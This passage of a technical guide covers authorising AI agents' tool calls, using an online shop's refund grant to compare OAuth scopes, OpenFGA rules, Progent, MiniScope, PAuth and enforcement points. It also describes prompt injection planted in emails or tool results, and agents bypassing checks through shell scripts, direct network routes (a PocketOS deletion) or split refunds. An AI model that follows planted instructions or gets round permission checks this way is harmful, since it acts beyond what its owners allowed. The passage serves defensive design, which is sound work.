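Some clients have handled step-up requests badly. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user's report from February about the code editor Cursor, describes having to log out completely to grant another scope. The report covers one version, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since. But a developer whose users have this trouble may request every scope at the start, so the shop should test its own clients before relying on narrow first tokens.

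With two scopes, the shop can separate agents that read orders from agents that issue refunds. It cannot separate one refund from another:

| Scopes in the token | Call | Result of the scope check |
|---|---|---|
| `orders:read` | Read order 4417 | Allowed |
| `orders:read` | Refund order 4417, £38 | Refused |
| Both | Refund order 4417, £38 | Allowed |
| Both | Refund order 4418, another customer's | Allowed |
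| Both | Refund order 4417, £3,800 | Allowed |

For each refund, the server checks that the token contains the scope `refunds:write`. The authorization server issued that token before the model wrote the order number or the amount, so the scope cannot depend on them. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to transfer money from permission to transfer $100 to Bob. They simulated calls that kept the approved operation but changed the amount or the recipient, and every one passed the scope check.

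Finer scopes help a little. The Model Context Protocol lets a server work out the required scope from a call's arguments, so the shop could require `refunds:large` for anything above £50. This works for a few price bands but not for individual orders, since 20,000 orders and five bands would need 100,000 scopes. A fixed scope also can't express an amount that depends on a later result. Sharma and colleagues give the example of transferring a quarter of a bank account's balance.

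OAuth also has extensions that carry more detail. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions token exchange, which can record that one party is acting for another, and Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry structured limits. Sharma and colleagues object that a request with exact values would need a new authorisation for every call. A limit such as "up to £50" would avoid that, but the tool server would still have to check each call against it. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation standards include neither extension, so the shop would have to make sure that its clients and servers supported them.

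Asking the user to confirm every call would let them check its arguments, but people tire of it. Sharma and colleagues argue that users cannot realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so they switch on automatic approval. A written grant moves most of the decision to the owner, who approves the limits once. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and 10 exceed £50, staff need to look at only those 10. The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

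Limits still allow some calls that nobody asked for. As Sharma and colleagues put it, a $500 cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. Preventing such calls requires a separate grant for each task.

### One grant in full

With these choices made, the shop's grant for refunds might read:

```
grant:          G-12
holder:         support-agent, acting for a signed-in customer
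server:         https://tools.shop.example/mcp
tool:           issue_refund, version 1.4.2
purpose:        refund orders that arrive broken
orders:         placed by that customer
amount:         at most £50 in total per order
data returned:  refund reference and status
sub-agents:     none
owner:          head of customer service
starts:         7 December 2026
expires:        end of 31 March 2027 (UTC)
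```

The words "in total" matter because two refunds of £38 on the same order would each be under £50 but would come to £76.

A program can't reliably enforce a sentence such as "placed by that customer", so the limits also need a form that software can evaluate. In OpenFGA, a model defines the possible relations. This one adapts patterns from OpenFGA's guides, with amounts in pence:

```
model
  schema 1.1

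type agent

type customer
  relations
    define served_by: [agent]

type tool
  relations
    define can_call: [agent with refund_terms]

type order
  relations
    define placed_by: [customer]
    define refund_tool: [tool]
    define can_refund: can_call from refund_tool and served_by from placed_by

condition refund_terms(amount: int, refunded: int, limit: int,
                       current_time: timestamp, expires: timestamp) {
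  amount > 0 && amount + refunded <= limit && current_time < expires
}
```

The line that defines `can_refund` expresses the overlap. The agent must hold a grant for the refund tool, *and* it must be serving the customer who placed the order. The grant itself is one stored relation, and the shop's order system supplies another:

```
- user: agent:support-agent
  relation: can_call
  object: tool:issue_refund/1.4.2
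  condition:
    name: refund_terms
    context:
      limit: 5000
      expires: "2027-04-01T00:00:00Z"

- user: customer:8812
  relation: placed_by
  object: order:4417
```

When a call arrives, the tool server queries OpenFGA to check whether `agent:support-agent` has the relation `can_refund` to `order:4417`. The query includes the amount, the total already refunded, the time, the tool's version and the customer the agent is serving. OpenFGA uses relations sent this way, called contextual tuples, for that check without storing them.

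| Request while serving customer 8812 | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent, order 4417, £38 | Yes | Both conditions hold |
| The same refund a second time | No | 3,800 + 3,800 is more than 5,000 |
| Support agent, order 4418 | No | Customer 9003 placed that order |
| Marketing agent, order 4417, £38 | No | It has no `can_call` relation |
| Support agent, tool version 1.5.0 | No | The grant covers only 1.4.2 |

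The server must not store the `served_by` relation in the database. The support agent may be talking to customers 8812 and 9003 at the same time, and if both relations were stored, customer 8812 could again have order 4418 refunded. The server should send only the customer for the current call, and take her identity from the login system, not from the model.

OpenFGA only checks whether an action is allowed, so the tool server has to request the check and enforce the result. The payment key itself still permits any refund. For external services like the payment provider, OpenFGA recommends defining tool permissions that are narrower than what the external credential allows. The tool's code also has to limit what data it returns, since the model above doesn't cover returned data.

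### The register

The register brings the grants together with the tools they cover. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* suggests recording each tool's approved version, required permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date. With an owner and the current grants added, the shop's entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` on `shop-tools` |
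| Approved version | 1.4.2 |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Permission required | Refunds in the payment system |
| Data | Order numbers and amounts, internal |
| Last security review | 1 December 2026 |
| Approval expires | 1 June 2027 |
| Grants | G-12 |

The tool and the grant have different owners here because one person is responsible for how the tool works and another for who uses it.

Recording one approved version, known as pinning, stops agents from using an update that nobody has reviewed. For a local server, the configuration file can name the exact version to install. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time, so the shop should also keep a copy of the approved tool list and treat any difference as a new, unapproved version. This comparison won't reveal a code change if the tool descriptions stay the same. Pinning also delays security fixes, so urgent ones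 need a faster review.

The register works only if software blocks anything not listed in it. The six agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key not in a trusted registry, and allowing only tools and versions on an approved list. AWS warns against keeping the register as a static document that agents can bypass. In AWS's own gateway, for example, a newly added tool is immediately available to every agent that can reach the gateway, unless the organisation adds a policy that denies access by default.

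For developers' machines, AWS describes a published list of approved servers. Agent programs fetch it at startup and then typically every 24 hours, block any server that isn't on it, and stop a server that has been removed. A removal can therefore take a day to reach a program that is already running.

Refusing everything unlisted delays new tools, and people who wait too long may set up a shadow server. The review can be shorter for tools that could do less damage. The shop might approve a tool that reads invented test data on the same day, with a two-week expiry, and keep the full review for tools that move money. AWS's guidance also allows an organisation to block MCP servers in general but permit a specific list for certain teams. The agencies recommend starting with restricted access and widening it as experience grows, so a tool can start work before anyone has settled its final limits.

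AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* sets out five levels of maturity, which an organisation can use to judge its progress:

| Level | Tool permissions | Register |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Agents can use every available tool | None |
| 2. Emerging | Each agent has its own identity and scoped permissions | A shared list that depends on reviewers' discipline |
| 3. Defined | Calls pass through a central gateway | Version-controlled, with permissions and review expiry |
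| 4. Proactive | The gateway denies by default and checks the arguments of every call | As at level 3, behind the gateway's policies |
| 5. Optimized | Attack exercises test the controls continuously | Software removes expired entries |

The levels are partly a guide to AWS products, several of which appear in the full descriptions. AWS gives no figures showing that organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents. Organisations also don't have to follow the levels in order. For example, a shop with written grants and a register that no software enforces is at level 2 at best, but it could add a default refusal to `issue_refund` without first building a gateway for all its other tools.

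## Narrowing a grant to the task in hand

The shop's grant for refunds, G-12, lets the support agent refund up to £50 on any order the signed-in customer has placed. Her complaint concerns a £38 refund on one order. If she has nine other orders, the agent also has permission to refund those while it deals with her message. More careful drafting can't remove this extra permission, because the head of customer service approved the grant in December for every refund until the end of March, without knowing which orders would arrive broken.

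Companies also give employees more permissions than each task needs. Someone who handles complaints gets a role that covers everything the job might involve, because requesting new permissions before each piece of work would often take longer than the work itself. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that agents don't need this compromise. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can work out the necessary permissions when somebody assigns the task. The agent can't misuse other credentials because it never receives them.

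It helps to narrow the grant before the agent starts work, because instructions planted in files and emails reach the agent only when it reads them. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts a task's limits before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available. Any sub-agents can then receive permissions only within those limits. But the task description can itself contain a stranger's words. A user may paste in an email, and at the shop the task is whatever the customer wrote.

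### Rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as "allow `issue_refund` if the order is 4417 and the amount is at most £38". Progent checks the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows. It returns the reason for a refusal to the agent, which can then try something else.

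Progent originally depended heavily on rules that people wrote by hand, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises as error-prone. The same paper warns that planted text in a tool's results could loosen the rules when Progent updated them. In the current version, people write only general rules that hold for every task. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the work goes on. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice:

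1. From the request alone, the model writes a rule that allows one search, for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting there. These allow new calls, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
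4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes a rule that allows this, the proposal again needs approval.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines which policy updates need approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Swapping one permission for another also needs approval because it allows something new.

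The approver can be a person or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion. Planted text in a tool's results can influence the model's proposal, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. But Shi and colleagues assume the user's request is benign, so a manipulated request could produce an over-broad policy from the start unless a person reviews that first policy.

With GPT-4o, now an old model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the protection came from the rules the model wrote, and the solver's check prevented nothing. Three kinds of attack aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly.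 When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

The AgentDojo figures exclude two attacks that steered the agent to a different legitimate hotel. Progent is not designed to stop such attacks, because the harmful call looks just like one the task needs.

Shi and colleagues do not count wrongly refused calls, but they report that the agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Shi and colleagues give no figure for delay, which could be substantial because Progent calls a model at the start of each task, after each tool call to decide whether the rules may need updating, and again if so.

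### The smallest set of scopes

MiniScope uses the OAuth scopes that services already offer, so nobody has to write rules. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe how it works:

1. MiniScope reads each service's documentation to learn which operations each scope permits.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it permits.
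4. The user approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them.
5. A checker compares each call with the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credential only if the call passes. The agent never holds that credential.

In symbols, step 3 is:

```
minimise    the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
subject to  every planned call having at least one
            chosen scope that permits it
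where       x(v) = 1 if scope v is chosen, otherwise 0
```

Picking the narrowest scope for each call wouldn't always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are each permitted by more than one scope. Xu notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether only one set of scopes has the smallest total. The total also ignores what the operations do. Of Xu's two BigQuery scopes, a plain count would rank the smaller one, which can write data, ahead of the larger read-only one.

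Planted text can change the agent's plan so that MiniScope requests more scopes. In the paper's example, the user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then requests full access to the mailbox. A user who wanted only a reply can refuse, but has to notice the broader request, and many people may not look that closely. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts, though many of those requests may have been reasonable.

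MiniScope also can't stop misuse within an approved scope. If the shop used MiniScope with the scope `refunds:write`, the refund for order 4418 would go through.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. They measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks it stopped. For tasks that involved several applications, the average time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, excluding users' response time. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead of the solver, the time was 20.50 seconds. Leading commercial models chose an optimal set of scopes for only 70% to 83% of requests.

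MiniScope doesn't block legitimate calls that its user has approved, so its main drawback is how often users have to confirm requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user.

The solver can also check an existing connection. Zhu and colleagues found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The connector could change and delete emails, although its interface advertised only the ability to read them. The paper dates from December 2025, so the connectors may have changed since.

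### Fewer tools at each step

Progent and MiniScope check a call after the model has chosen it. A filter can act earlier by removing tools from the list the model chooses from. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools available at each step. It aims for a balance, because an agent can keep tools it doesn't need or fail to use ones it does. At the shop, the agent might see only `read_order` at first. `issue_refund` would appear once the order system had confirmed a delivery problem, then disappear after the refund.

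*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes how such a filter can work. Each tool has a machine-readable description of how it advances a task. The filter shows only the tools necessary for progress towards the goal, and hides risky ones until a trusted source supplies evidence of authorisation. An adjustable penalty sets how heavily risk counts, so an operator can trade some completed tasks for more safety.

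Whether an attacker can widen the tool list depends on what the filter accepts as evidence. If the filter accepts a customer's own message as proof that a parcel arrived broken, she can make the refund tool appear by writing that it did. Accepting only a courier's report prevents this, but a manipulated goal could still make a harmful tool look necessary.

A tool list also does not restrict arguments, so once `issue_refund` is available, the list alone cannot allow a refund for order 4417 and block one for order 4418. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler filter, in which a model chose the tools once, before the task began. The filter let more attacks through and reduced the number of completed tasks, because it had to allow every use of a tool or none.

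### Permission from the wording of the task

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose in place of OAuth scopes, treats the task itself as the authorisation. Suppose a user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

1. The servers receive the user's task, and each uses its own language model to translate it into the call it should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`.
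2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records where the value came from.
3. The agent sends Chase the transfer and the envelope.
4. Chase checks the signature and the calculation. It accepts $100 to Citi, but asks the user about $101 or any other recipient.

The language model's work ends with step 1, and every later check follows fixed rules. Chase works out what to expect from the task, so planted text that the agent reads while working can't change those expectations, though a manipulated task can. PAuth assumes that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it and that the wording is unambiguous.

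Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks, 26 of which needed at least five tool calls, and on 634 adversarial calls that changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of wrongful refusals on similar work could be as high as 3%. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves, and everyday requests are often less clear than its tasks. The delay comes mainly from the translation each server makes at the start of a task.

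At the shop, PAuth would have to be used with the standing grant. If the customer asks for a refund on order 4418, her task authorises that refund even if the order belongs to somebody else. Sharma and colleagues treat general access rules as a separate layer that can operate alongside PAuth. G-12 would add the rule that the order must be hers.

### Making the agent pay for privilege

An agent may need a permission for only part of a task. *CreepScope* (2026) is about the exposure that remains when an agent keeps a permission after using it. Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues propose but have not tested, addresses this by charging the agent for as long as it holds extra permissions. The scheme has five parts:

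- The *baseline* is the small set of permissions the agent always holds, free of charge.
- The *envelope* is the most that its owner lets it request.
- The *ceiling* is a set of combinations it may never hold.
- A *lease* gives each extra permission an end date.
- A *budget*, which refills over time, pays for what the agent holds.

A separate program issues the credentials and enforces all five. The price depends partly on power. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, through this multiplier:

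```
multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. The Agents Rule of Two forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and outside effects. Under this rule, the multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the issuing program always refuses the third. Giving up a permission doesn't lower the multiplier, because the permission's label stays with the session.

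At the shop, the ceiling would block a refund once the support agent had read both a customer's message and her private records. The shop would have to redesign the work, for example by keeping private records away from the agent that reads messages.

The new element is that the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, can see the prices, so it can pick a lower-priced tool or return a permission early. A manipulated task could lead it to waste its budget on permissions inside the envelope, but could not take it past the envelope or the ceiling.

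The nearest evidence is the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues on labelling tools with their privilege. The labels reduced how often models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave only response times had no such effect. But on most models, privilege labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a higher-privilege tool until the ordinary ones had failed. The experiment also had no budget or leases, so it doesn't show whether agents would manage them sensibly.

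### An evaluation on 600 office tasks

All these methods need a reasonable estimate of what a task requires. In September 2026, Noyan tested how well software can make that estimate from the task description. In this design, an agent receives a permission only if it passes three layers:

- The *role ceiling* lists everything the agent's department may use.
- The *task classifier* reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
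- The *prohibitions* break up dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both.

The data consists of 600 task descriptions that a language model wrote for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15, and an independent expert's labels agreed closely with these. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing. The evaluation compares predicted permissions with the labels, and no agent carried out the tasks.

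Noyan compared three classifiers: a simple statistical method based on word frequencies; Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that received six examples in its instructions; and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that an organisation can run itself and that took about 14 minutes to train. The surplus score in the table adds 3 for each unnecessary high-risk permission, 2 for medium risk and 1 for low risk. All 15 permissions have a total weight of 31.

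| Measure | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Average precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Average surplus score per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use that required a classifier to deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and to have a precision of at least 0.90. No classifier met both conditions at any of the six settings tested. In a hypothetical version of the RoBERTa system, a fixed list of allowed recipients for external email raised precision to 0.940, but 18% of tasks still lacked a necessary permission.

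Noyan then combined the layers, using RoBERTa-large at a stricter setting, and measured how much of the total weight of 31 each combination removed:

| Condition | Weight removed | Tasks denied a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task (C0) | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling (C1) | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone (S2) | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier (C2) | 84.4% | 23% |
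| All three layers (C3) | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit because it counts necessary permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. It is also measured from a starting point of all 15 permissions, which few organisations would give every agent. The role ceiling is a more realistic starting point, and the classifier still removed 78.3% of the weight left under it.

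The prohibitions removed nothing further, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Without the classifier, the prohibitions reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6.0%, 22.2% and 31.1% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission of the pair. Noyan therefore recommends applying the prohibitions when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

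With only 100 test tasks, the 21% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. The training and test tasks also come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned those departments' habits and could do worse in a new one. Most importantly, every task was legitimate, so the evaluation measures how much unnecessary permission the system removes but not how many attacks that would stop. Noyan warns that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker manipulated the task description.

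### What each refusal costs

Noyan's figures also show the extra work a narrower grant creates. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 such tasks a day, and a person spends two minutes approving each one that the system wrongly refuses. The settings below are confidence thresholds. At a stricter setting, the classifier must be more confident that the task needs a permission before the system grants it.

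| Method | Surplus score per task | Wrongful refusals | Approval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling only | About 17 | 20 | 40 minutes |
| Haiku, loosest setting | 2.88 | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Haiku, stricter tiered setting | 0.91 | 140 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| RoBERTa, stricter tiered setting | 0.53 | 210 | 7 hours |
| RoBERTa, strictest setting | 0.42 | 270 | 9 hours |

The first score is an estimate, based on the role ceiling leaving a weight of 22.35 per task, of which the tasks need about 5. Moving from the ceiling to the loosest classifier removes about 14 points of surplus per task and adds 80 refusals a day. The last step, between the two RoBERTa settings, adds 60 refusals but removes only 0.11 points, so it removes far less surplus per added refusal. The points reflect risk categories, not money, so a company would need its own estimate of possible losses to decide where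 to stop narrowing.

Frequent refusals also tire the approvers. In this example every refused task is legitimate, so an approver who says yes 270 times a day may miss the one request that an attacker caused.

Changing the threshold won't fix every error. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive ones it didn't need. More precise permissions may help with both errors. In Noyan's test, the permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining surplus score because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity before working on a better classifier.

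### When a fixed grant is better

A fixed grant suits work that needs the same few permissions every time and can do little damage. The shop's small refunds are an example, because G-12 already caps the loss. Each day, 190 refunds go through without staff approval. If a classifier wrongly refused 21% of them, staff would have about 40 more requests a day to approve, mostly to protect small sums.

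A fixed grant also suits the nightly stock count, because the count uses the same tools every night and nobody is awake to approve a call that has been refused. Urgent work, such as restoring a failed website, may also be better with a fixed grant that somebody has tested in advance. The same may be true when strangers write the task description, because what they write can't change a fixed grant.

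Task-specific permission is more useful for a general assistant that summarises documents in the morning and changes code in the afternoon, because a standing grant would have to cover both jobs all day. The organisation should still keep a standing grant as the outer limit, so that manipulating a task can't give the agent permissions beyond it.

An organisation that is unsure can begin with what Noyan calls an observe-only deployment, in which the classifier records which permissions it would have withheld but the agent keeps its existing grant. After a few weeks, the organisation can count how many legitimate tasks the classifier would have interrupted and decide whether the smaller grant is worth that many approvals.

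## Checking every call where it is executed

A grant has no effect unless a program refuses the calls the grant doesn't cover. An enforcement point is a place on a call's path where a program can stop the call before it takes effect.

Written instructions to the agent can't replace a check on every call. Microsoft tested an agent protected only by safety instructions, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones. It reports a violation rate of 26.67% and says that more than one in four attacks succeeded. Microsoft published the figure to introduce its own enforcement software, and newer models may do better. But *Authorization in MCP systems* (Andreasyan, 2026) points out that instructions that usually work are easy to mistake for a control. Andreasyan works for Cerbos, which sells authorisation software, and its staff have written much of the recent material on this subject.

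### Four places to stop a refund

The shop could check a refund in the agent program, in a gateway (a program that relays calls between agents and tool servers), in the tool server or in the payment system.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it usually lacks | Refunds that never pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Tool, arguments, signed-in user, conversation so far | Who placed the order | Those from other programs, or from a script the agent starts |
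| Gateway | Caller's token, tool, arguments | Who placed the order | Those through local servers or direct connections to a server |
| Tool server | Caller's token, tool, arguments, the order itself | What the agent did on other servers | Those sent straight to the payment system with its key |
| Payment system | Its key, the operation, the payment | Which agent and customer asked | None |

The agent program has the most context, since it holds the conversation and a record of every tool the agent has used. But a tool server can't rely on the agent program to check calls, because it can't verify that the program did so.

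Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a gateway can read the tool's name from a header, but the order number is in the body of the request. Andreasyan contrasts this with an ordinary web request such as `GET /customers/12345`, where any gateway can read the customer number in the address. A gateway that reads only MCP headers can decide whether the support agent may call `issue_refund`, but not whether it may refund order 4418. A gateway should also confirm that the header matches the body, because a client could write `read_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body. Baran (2026), also of Cerbos, notes in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* that the gateway he describes stores only a limited amount of each request before deciding, so anything beyond that amount does not affect the decision.

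The tool server can look up the order just before it pays and prevent an error that an earlier check might miss. Suppose two refunds of £38 for order 4417 arrive at the same moment. Both checks find that the shop has refunded nothing, so both pass, and the customer receives £76. The server can avoid this by checking the total and reserving the new refund in a single database transaction.

Every refund reaches the payment system, whichever route it takes, but the shop can't install its own check there. It has to use the limits the provider offers for its keys.

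An agent with a general shell tool can bypass the first three checks. The agent program may record that the agent ran `python refund.py`, but the script can contact the payment system directly, using any key it can read. An agent with a direct network route can bypass the checks without a shell. At PocketOS, the agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway's interface, so a gateway in front of the company's tool servers would not have stopped it.

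The shop can close this route by keeping keys out of files the agent can read and by blocking the agent's machine from connecting to anything except the gateway and a few approved addresses. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* also recommends enforcing access rules in the software that handles tool calls and at the network layer. Cloudflare sells network controls, but the PocketOS deletion supports the advice.

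### Measured delay and coverage

One worry about checking every call is that it will slow the agent down. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured the delay for *AEGIS*, a system that adds a check to the agent program. One added line of code modifies the libraries through which the program communicates with its model. When the model proposes a tool call, AEGIS pauses the agent and sends the tool name and arguments to a separate service, which works in three stages:

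1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as destructive database commands, and for leaks of private data.
3. It applies the organisation's own rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice the delay. The service ran locally, and a remote one would add network time.

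AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues built from published techniques to test it, but they acknowledge that it may miss new variants. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition.

These results also concern suspicious text, and a wrongful refund need not contain any, since the order number 4418 is not suspicious in itself. A rule in the third stage could cap refunds at £50, but it couldn't look up who placed the order, because the rules only describe acceptable arguments. AEGIS supports 14 agent frameworks but doesn't cover calls that bypass its modified libraries, so the shop would still need a check further along the call's path.

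### Hiding a tool and refusing it

Kubernetes is a system for running software in containers across many machines, and `mcp-server-kubernetes` is a tool server that lets agents manage it. The server had three settings that its documentation described as access controls. One allowed only read-only tools, another only non-destructive tools, and the third only the tools on a list.

GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), a security advisory, explains that the server applied these settings when it listed its tools but not when it executed them. In outline, the code did this:

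```
on tools/list:  return only the tools that the settings allow
on tools/call:  find the named tool and run it
```

Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found the fault. In the test that GitHub describes, `kubectl_delete` was missing from the tool list under all three settings, yet a direct call to it deleted a pod (a group of containers). Other hidden tools could run commands inside containers or manage the machines themselves. The server could require a login token, but the token controlled only who could connect. A client restricted to `kubectl_get`, which reads information, could log in and then call `kubectl_delete`.

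The fault's public identifier is CVE-2026-46519. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists all versions before 3.6.0 as affected. Version 3.6.0 fixed it by applying the same filter at the start of each call:

```
on tools/call:  if the settings don't allow the tool, return an error
                otherwise run it
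```

The damage a caller could do depended on the permissions of the server's Kubernetes account. GitHub says that development and test systems commonly give the server an administrator account, which would have let any client that could connect take over the whole cluster. If the account had been read-only, Kubernetes itself would have refused the deletion.

A server that hides a tool from an agent still needs to refuse unauthorised calls to it. Refusal stops the action and can leave a record of the attempt. Hiding the tool makes an attempt less likely, because a model won't plan to use a tool that isn't in its list. Andreasyan adds that a shorter list takes up less of the model's context and helps it choose better, though he gives no measurements.

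Hiding forbidden tools can also let an agent continue with the permitted ones. Baran describes a proxy that removes forbidden tools from a request before forwarding it to the model. Because the agent receives an ordinary reply and may have no indication that a tool was removed, the proxy should log each removal.

How the server words a refusal affects what the agent does next. Andreasyan warns that an agent which receives only "Access denied" may try again with different arguments, and recommends giving the reason and a next step, such as asking a person to approve the refund. If the reason states a £50 limit, however, the agent might split a £76 refund into two, which is another reason for the shop's limit to cover the total per order.

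### One refund through AuthZEN

An enforcement point can have a separate decision service evaluate the rules. It sends the service a question and acts on the answer, as the shop's tool server does with OpenFGA. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines a common form for the question so that products from different suppliers can work together. The question has four parts: the subject who wants something done, the action, the resource it affects and the context.

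Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) apply this to tool calls in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*. A tool's definition includes a mapping that shows where to find each part. In the notation of their first draft, the mapping for refunds could be:

```
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{"type": "'customer'", "id": "token.sub"}],
  "resource": [{"type": "'order'", "id": "params.arguments.order_id"}],
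  "context":  [{"agent":  "token.client_id",
                "amount": "params.arguments.amount"}]
}
```

When the support agent asks to refund order 4417, the gateway first verifies the token's signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry. It then fills in the mapping from the token and the call. The mapping doesn't specify an action, so the gateway uses the tool's name:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "customer", "id": "8812"},
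  "action":   {"name": "issue_refund"},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "4417"},
  "context":  {"agent": "support-agent", "amount": 38}
}
```

The decision service compares this with grant G-12 and returns `true`, and the gateway forwards the call to the tool server. For order 4418, which another customer placed, the service returns `false`. The gateway must then return an error without running the tool, so the payment system never receives a request. Some tools need more than one permission. Copying a file, for instance, requires permission to read one location and write to another. The gateway then requests a decision on each and blocks the call if either is `false`.

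The question doesn't include the order's owner or the amount already refunded, so the decision service has to get both from the shop's order system. The token has to identify the customer as well as the agent. Olivier (2026) notes in *MCP authorization standards* that OAuth tokens for agents have no standard field for the person the agent is serving. If the shop's token names only the support agent, the decision service can't distinguish customer 8812 from customer 9003.

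The tool server supplies the mapping, and a faulty or malicious server could misdescribe its own tool, so the shop should review the mapping along with the rest of the tool's definition. Tulshibagwale and Olivier warn that no AuthZEN check takes place unless an enforcement point on the path reads the mapping.

AuthZEN's general interface became a final standard in January 2026, but the MCP profile is still a draft. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that its working group had adopted the profile as an official draft. On 31 July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) announced in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* that the work now consisted of two drafts, a general framework and a part specific to MCP. A later version must become an "Implementer's Draft" before the foundation can approve a final version. The July examples already use a different notation from the one above, so anyone who adopts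 the profile now will probably have to rewrite the mappings.

The first draft also lets each tool's developer choose the names of actions and resources. *Updated COAZ proposal* (Auto De Medeiros, 2026), a message to the working group in March, notes that some members wanted standard names. Without them, one server might call an operation `refund` and another might call it `issue_refund`, and the shop's rules would have to cover both.

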